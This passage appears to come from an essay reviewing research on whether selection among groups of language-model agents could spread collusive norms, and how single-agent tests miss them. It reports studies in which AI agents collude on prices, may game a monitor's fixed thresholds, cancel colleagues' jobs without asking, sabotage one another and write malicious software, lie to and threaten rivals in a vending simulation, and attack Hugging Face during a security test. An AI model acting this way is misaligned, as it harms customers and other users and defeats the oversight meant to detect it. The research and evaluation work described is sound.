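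| Rules | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Public rules with enforcement | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference. Under the enforced rules, a program monitored the firms' public output for signs of market division. It issued warnings first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm from the market. Each round, it reported the firms' standing and how to restore it. It issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the firms were responding to actual penalties and not just the threat of them.

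Collusion dropped sharply, but the researchers graded it by the same features the program looked for, specialisation and concentration. Firms that had merely learned to stay below the program's thresholds would also have received good grades. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds.

A written ban can reduce collusion in other settings. Keppo and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, and their average price fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. GPT-5-mini was also one of the models in the two-good market, where it colluded more with the ban than without it. Perhaps a high price is easier for a model to classify as collusion than a decision to produce less of one good, but neither study tested this.

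Selection would probably widen the difference between bans and fines. A ban doesn't reduce the profits of agents that ignore it. An operator that copied the most profitable markets would therefore favour agents that ignored the ban and prompts that had lost it through rewording.

Fines reduce the profit from collusion. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a penalty deters collusion if its size multiplied by its probability is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the two-seller market above, each seller gains 11.4 per round. Colluding sellers would therefore have to pay a fine equal to a full round's profit, 33.7, in at least 34% of rounds. If they paid it more often than that, competing markets would earn more than colluding ones, and an operator who ranked markets by profit after fines would select against collusion. The operator would also select for any collusion that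 the program failed to detect.

### Does collusion need selection?

None of these agents needed selection to collude. Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that published documents about competition law, including papers on collusion between algorithms, influence the models. Lee found that across 220 starts each, Claude always opened at 2.50 and Gemini always opened at 3.00. They set these prices before seeing a rival's price, so they already had these habits when they entered the market.

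This objection is right about where collusion comes from. If AI sellers turn out to charge high prices, the simplest explanation will be that their models do so by default, and anyone who credits selection will need a neutral condition to rule that out. But selection can make a habit common without having created it. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that prices in markets with only language-model agents ranged from near the monopoly level to the competitive level, depending on how the agents were set up. That would give selection a lot of variation between markets to act on.

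### Would it survive more sellers and different models?

Collusion might also be too fragile to spread. Keppo and colleagues tested this with agents built on DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how far average prices rose above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
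| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that doesn't | 7% |
| One language-model agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |

Five sellers never reached sustained collusion in 1,000 rounds. The profit from undercutting helps to explain why the number of sellers matters. In the two-seller market above, a seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.47 raises its profit by about 9%. In Lee's four-seller market, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold the monopoly price raises its profit by about 70%, from 0.20 to 0.34. The other three are left with 0.08 each, roughly what they would earn under competition, so a single newcomer that refuses to collude can wipe out the others' gains.

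Differences between models are a less reliable safeguard. Mixed pairs in the two-good market colluded about as much as same-model pairs. In Lee's experiment, profits in markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers rose 92% of the way to the monopoly level, more than either model achieved alone. Only the market with one seller from each of the four developers, at 2%, was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling on stable prices, so the outcome depends heavily on which models are present as well as how many.

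Cahyono notes that Q-learning programs adapt to the partners they trained with, so their collusion tends to break down when new rivals enter. Language-model agents can rebuild it with a new partner if collusion is still rewarded.

Selection would favour collusion less in markets where it keeps collapsing, because sellers there would earn little more than sellers in competitive markets. It would favour collusion most where there are few sellers and new ones rarely enter.

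### When sellers succeed or fail together

The most serious objection is that real markets seldom reward all sellers jointly. Rival sellers usually have different owners, and each owner keeps whichever agent earns it the most. Retaliation can still lead to selection for collusion under these conditions, as the ten-round example shows. Without retaliation, selection for collusion requires someone who benefits from the earnings of several competing sellers and decides which of them to copy.

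A single owner may be in that position. Suppose the advertising firm has two teams in each of 100 cities, and the teams in a city compete for the same clients. Copying the teams that earn the most individually favours those that take clients from their colleagues, whereas copying the pair with the highest combined earnings favours pairs that avoid undercutting each other. A manager might well choose the second method to stop the teams from fighting over clients, and raise prices without intending to.

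A vendor can do the same for firms that have no connection with one another. Suppose it sells pricing agents to many firms and must choose between a version that always charges 1.92 and one that always charges 1.47. If every seller that isn't a customer charges 1.47, the low-price version earns 22.3 against any rival. The high-price version earns 33.7 against another customer of the vendor and 11.8 against anyone else, so it earns more on average if the vendor supplies more than about 48% of its customers' rivals. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The study did not show selection, but a vendor comparing its customers' margins would have seen the benefit only where both stations used pricing software, whether or not it had supplied both.

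How a vendor tests its product could determine which version it chooses. If it gives each version to a random half of its customers, and they compete only with one another, the version that charges 1.92 earns about 23 on average and the one that charges 1.47 earns about 30. If it assigns versions by city instead, the 1.92 version earns 33.7 and the 1.47 version earns 22.3. A careful analyst has good reason to test by city, because sellers in the same city affect one another's sales, but that test would lead the vendor to choose the collusive version.

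The vendor could also push sellers towards collusion by retraining the model they share. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analysed two sellers that rely on the same model. The model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and it changes as its developer retrains it. If its recommendations follow that tendency only loosely, the sellers always end up competing in the long run. Collusion becomes possible once the recommendations follow the tendency consistently enough to pass a critical threshold. Firms that configure a model to give reproducible answers, as they might for any important decision, could cross this threshold without noticing.

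A shared prompt ties sellers together less firmly. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT already offered user-built pricing assistants, so competing sellers could easily end up with identical instructions. But if each seller chooses its assistant based on its own earnings, a seller whose prompt leads it to undercut the others can still win their customers. Joint selection begins when the prompt's author keeps or discards each version based on how well all its users do in markets where they compete with one another.

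## Whether tests of single models would reveal group norms

Premise 5 is that tests of one model or agent at a time miss the norms that selection among groups would favour. For example, a vendor of pricing agents could test every version before release and still sell one that colludes. If its testers gave a single agent a product and some simulated customers, they would see it pick a high price, which is correct for a seller without competitors.

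A test of a single agent could miss a group norm for three reasons. The norm might be impossible to detect by studying one agent, however thoroughly. It might appear only in situations that the testers don't create. Or the testers might see the behaviour and judge it harmless, because it does no damage when only one agent does it.

### What a single agent can reveal

In principle, tests of single agents could reveal all but a few group norms. Suppose a tester knew how likely each member of a team was to take each action after every possible history, meaning everything the agent has seen so far, including its colleagues' messages and its own notes. If the tester also knew who sees what and when, a computer could simulate the team and reproduce its customs, as Flint and colleagues' simulations did for the naming game.

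Even complete knowledge of this kind gives only the odds of each outcome. Two teams with the same model and prompts can settle on opposite conventions by chance, and testing a fresh copy of the model won't show which team has which. The teams differ in what their agents remember, so a tester can usually identify a team's convention by copying one of its agents, memories included, and having the copy play the next round.

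Knowing how often a single agent takes each action is not enough to reveal a group norm. Suppose ten agents each send a job to one of two servers, and each server can handle five jobs. If every agent tosses its own coin to choose a server, the group completes 8.8 jobs on average. If all ten follow the same coin toss, they all choose the same server and complete five. In both cases, a tester who measured one agent at a time would find that the agent chose each server half the time.

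*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose between services. Each agent's prompt included a number. The researchers grouped the same set of prompts in two ways, so that the nine members of a group had either the same number or different ones. With two of the models, the grouping barely changed how often agents chose each service, but it markedly changed how much work the groups completed.

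A behaviour can also be visible but look innocent. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents, each maximising its own profit, sold goods they all bought at the same wholesale price. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. A single agent that matches a rival's price looks like an ordinary shopkeeper, so a tester would have to ask what happens when every seller does the same.

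For most norms, then, premise 5 is defensible only if it means that solo tests don't sample the situations in which the norm appears. How serious this is depends on how many situations there are.

### Too many histories

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* tested each agent's program against every possible history of a small game. The game had four players and seven rounds, and each player learned only how many of its three opponents had cooperated in the previous round. That number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the number of possible histories quadruples each round, from one before the first round to 4,096 before the seventh, for a total of 5,461.

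Their main experiments used 20 rounds and as many as 256 players. The same arithmetic gives these totals:

| Players | Rounds | Possible histories |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 5,461 |
| 4 | 20 | about 370 billion |
| 64 | 20 | about 2 × 10³⁴ |
| 256 | 20 | about 6 × 10⁴⁵ |

Testing one program for the 64-player game at a billion histories a second would take almost 50 million times the age of the universe, even though the players have only two possible actions and never talk. If agents can send messages, a single ten-word message from a thousand-word vocabulary has 10³⁰ possible forms. In the naming game, remembering 50 games instead of five would increase an agent's possible memory states from 1,365 to about 1.7 × 10³⁰.

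Most of these histories don't matter. If an agent responds only to whether anyone defected in the last round, a few trials are enough to describe it completely. But the tester has to know which features matter, and these can be hard to guess. In the naming game, the bias towards M appeared only after agents had failed with both letters.

Most histories also never happen, but a tester can't sample only those that will, because nobody knows before release which customs teams will later develop. Records can also miss the threat that enforces a norm. If sellers hold their prices because they expect retaliation, nobody undercuts and nobody retaliates, so the records show only steady prices. To see the threat, a tester has to make one seller break the norm.

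### Teams that are less careful than their members

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

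No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. That brings the average cost to $1,445 even with no false alarms. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

A single agent did the whole job. In the ordinary team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. A second task was to build a news recommender, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught, and for news it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

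| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of single agents, and a good team result on one task would not have guaranteed a good result on the other.

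Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or fix it when they noticed. The researchers then tried several remedies. The next table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after controlling for whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

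| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Gain not explained by testing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished system and let it change any file. Combining a lead with a written specification was the most reliable remedy on both tasks, although Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below a single agent on the news task. The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

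The evidence that testing and fixing explain part of the gap is stronger for sepsis than for news, where they consistently did so with only one model. Even for sepsis, the researchers did not control which runs included a test, so runs with a test might have differed in other ways. The evidence on safety leads is better because the researchers controlled whether a team had one.

Testing a model alone can mislead. In the experiment, two teams of copies of the same model differed by an average of 26 points on sepsis because of an instruction about who was responsible, but a test of the model alone would give the same result for both teams. However, the experiment did not select among teams, and staying within one's assigned task may not be a norm. A coder might do so only because its instructions describe one part of the program.

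In principle, a test of a single agent could reveal the failure. A tester could give one agent an eighth of the work, along with a faulty program assembled from other agents' parts, and see whether it reported the fault. But the tester would have to suspect the problem first, and might not object to the behaviour. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can also do harm.

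Selection could make matters worse. In the sepsis task, programs that discharge more patients cost less but miss more cases, so an operator who ranked teams by cost alone would tend to copy the less careful ones.

Groups can also do worse than a single agent when their members all have the same job. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a post. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were scattered among individual members. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time.

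### Agents that serve different people

The agents in a team usually have the same employer, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and have to share something scarce. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and compared a single coordinator agent serving everybody with a team in which each person has a separate agent. The agents in a team could message one another.

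The table gives results for two models in three of the settings. For the computing budget and the code queue, the figure is the value of completed work as a share of the maximum possible value. For the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
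|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Fully booked clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

In the computing-budget setting, the researchers also tested an agent working for one person without competition for the budget. Teams with eight or 16 users did worse than both this agent and the coordinator. An agent that does the job well alone can therefore still belong to a group that does it badly.

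Team size mattered too. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. For GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Paliskara and colleagues used different scenarios for different team sizes, so size may not be the only cause. Still, a test with four agents would have given little warning that most agents in a team of 16 would take no action.

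Some agents cancelled or cut back their colleagues' jobs without asking. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. An agent tested alone has no colleagues' jobs to cancel. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an operator who copied the highest-scoring teams might spread the habit.

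The meal and trip setting comes closest to a failure that no study of a single agent could reveal. In at least 94% of the runs in which a team placed an order or made a booking, someone had sent the user's request to the agent that did so. But the request was in that agent's context, the text it could see, in only 47% to 67% of runs. Often it was still waiting in a queue. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with software that blocked the final step until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without this block. The messaging software was partly at fault, so a test would have to include it.

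These are mostly failures of coordination, and Paliskara and colleagues did not test whether agents learned them from one another or passed them on. The failures show that agents can perform well individually and still do badly as a group. They are weaker evidence that testing agents individually would miss a stable norm, which might be easier to find because it recurs.

### How checks can succeed

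Some norms are written down in prompts and shared notes, which operators can read, as Pilgrim and colleagues read their evolved prompts. Operators could also have a language model search these texts for agreements about prices or clients. But the effects of a rule aren't always clear from its wording. A rule such as "avoid price wars" may look like ordinary business advice until every seller follows it.

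Strategies written as computer code are easier to check, because a tester can run them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* describes an inexpensive test in which a model's collective and selfish programs play together in different proportions, in groups of four to 256. In the shared-resource game, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four whatever the proportions. In groups of 64, even groups containing only its collective programs achieved just half the possible welfare. The test revealed this serious weakness only because the researchers tried large groups. The test also depends on the programs staying fixed, whereas most language-model agents decide what to do as they go along.

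For agents without fixed programs, a tester can start from a history that has already occurred instead of searching through billions of possible histories for a relevant one. An operator can save a team mid-task, copy one member with its memories and test how it responds to a new situation. The copy needs its memories, because wiping them ended the collusion in Cahyono's experiment. A tester who examined fresh copies there would have found nothing wrong. A tester can also change one event, for example by having a colleague cut its price, and see whether the agent retaliates.

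Another test is to copy the advertising firm's teams and shuffle the copied agents into new teams, with each agent keeping its own prompt and memories. If agents that held their prices stop doing so among new colleagues, the behaviour depended on the team. If they continue, it is more likely a habit that each agent would show anywhere.

Both tests require access to a team after it has developed its customs. The company that trained the model usually lacks this access, because the prompts, notes and memories belong to the firms that use the model. Those firms have access but may have no reason to look, especially if the custom is profitable.

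A developer that tests whole groups before release may find problems itself. Anthropic put three agents running on the same model on one project and gave them conflicting goals. The agents sabotaged one another's work, locked one another out and wrote malicious software. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models either ended by force or never settled. Such tests let a developer compare how copies of each model treat one another, which it could not do by testing one copy at a time.

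Group tests take a lot of compute, however. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens. They normally ran each scenario 20 times, which at the same rate would take 68 billion. Most of the scenarios simulate a single night, morning or shared booking, whereas a firm's teams might work together for months. The results also may not hold for larger groups, since Flint and colleagues found that adding agents can reverse a group's preferred convention.

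Selection makes rare norms a particular problem for testing. Suppose one new team in ten settles on holding its prices. Ten trial runs have a 35% chance of producing no such team, and testers would need 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Even if they saw the norm once, they might dismiss it as unusual. But if the norm raises earnings and copied teams inherit it, repeated selection can make it common. So a test that correctly finds a norm to be rare before release doesn't show that it will stay rare.

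### What evaluators test now

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that its automated search for misaligned behaviour has "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios". The alignment tests also focus more on the model itself, run with various prompts and supporting software, than on particular products. They would therefore be unlikely to catch a norm that a customer's teams of agents had stored in their notes.

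The same card includes tests of teams, but they measure how well and how fast the teams work. In one, five agents worked together to rebuild existing computer programs. They reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent needed, though at a higher cost. A team could do well on this test whatever customs its members had developed for dealing with outsiders.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) found only one multi-agent test in system cards, apart from some basic tests of what groups can do in the card for Claude Opus 5. That test was Vending Bench Arena, where agents run competing vending businesses. In the simulation, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training Claude to resist hostile agents and to other training for business tasks, and it disappeared when the company left both out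 for Opus 4.8. The test revealed collusion that came from training, so Anthropic could remove the cause. Changing the next model's training might not have removed the collusion if it had instead built up in customers' copied teams.

Coverage of group behavior may be growing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section from the alignment chapter of the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 under the heading "The Anti-Swarm".

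Researchers had asked for such work earlier. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It calls for new ways to detect these risks as they arise and for safety research that goes beyond single systems. Anderson quotes its warning that groups could develop dangerous goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual". That warning is compatible with the view that norms are seldom invisible in principle, since a goal that belongs to no one agent can still result from how each responds to the others.

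Anderson's position is close to the defensible version of premise 5. He accepts that a test of one agent might in theory bring out the same behaviour, but argues that it can't show how a larger group would develop. In his main example, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Some of the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so, which an agent tested alone could not do. But Anderson also notes that agents probably found the others' messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have strengthened a tendency that solo tests could have found.

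### An assessment of evolvability

A tester can examine a group thoroughly and still not know whether selection will change it later. Rana and Singh propose an additional check, an "evolvability risk assessment", which would look at the whole deployed system for five properties:

- agents can start new copies or instances
- prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- rewriting, retraining or merging produces new variants
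- rewards, market performance or other pressures favour some variants
- agents can act on the outside world, for example through browsers or cloud services

They argue that existing frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, don't by themselves identify when a deployed system has become a population that selection can act on.

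The advertising firm would have most of these properties. Its teams inherit notes, their prompts change, the firm keeps the teams that earn the most, and the agents deal with real clients. Whether it has the first property depends on whether a program or an employee copies the teams.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact systems to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and settings. These records would be especially useful for finding selected norms. If most of the firm's teams hold their prices, an investigator could see whether those teams all descend from one early team or adopted the practice separately. The investigator could also check whether teams with the practice had left more copies than teams without it, as Pilgrim and colleagues did for individual agents.

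The proposed release rules would do less to prevent such norms because they are aimed at agents that escape human control. They forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and they require developers to be able to revoke and shut down each variant. The advertising firm could follow all of these rules and still copy its colluding teams every month. No data support the proposal yet, and it doesn't specify how strong inheritance or selection must be before a system counts as too evolvable.

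The five properties also don't distinguish between copying single agents and copying whole teams. An assessor could ask which the operator does, and whether copied teams keep their shared notes and memories. An operator that copies whole teams with their notes and memories has the most reason to test the teams as they are.
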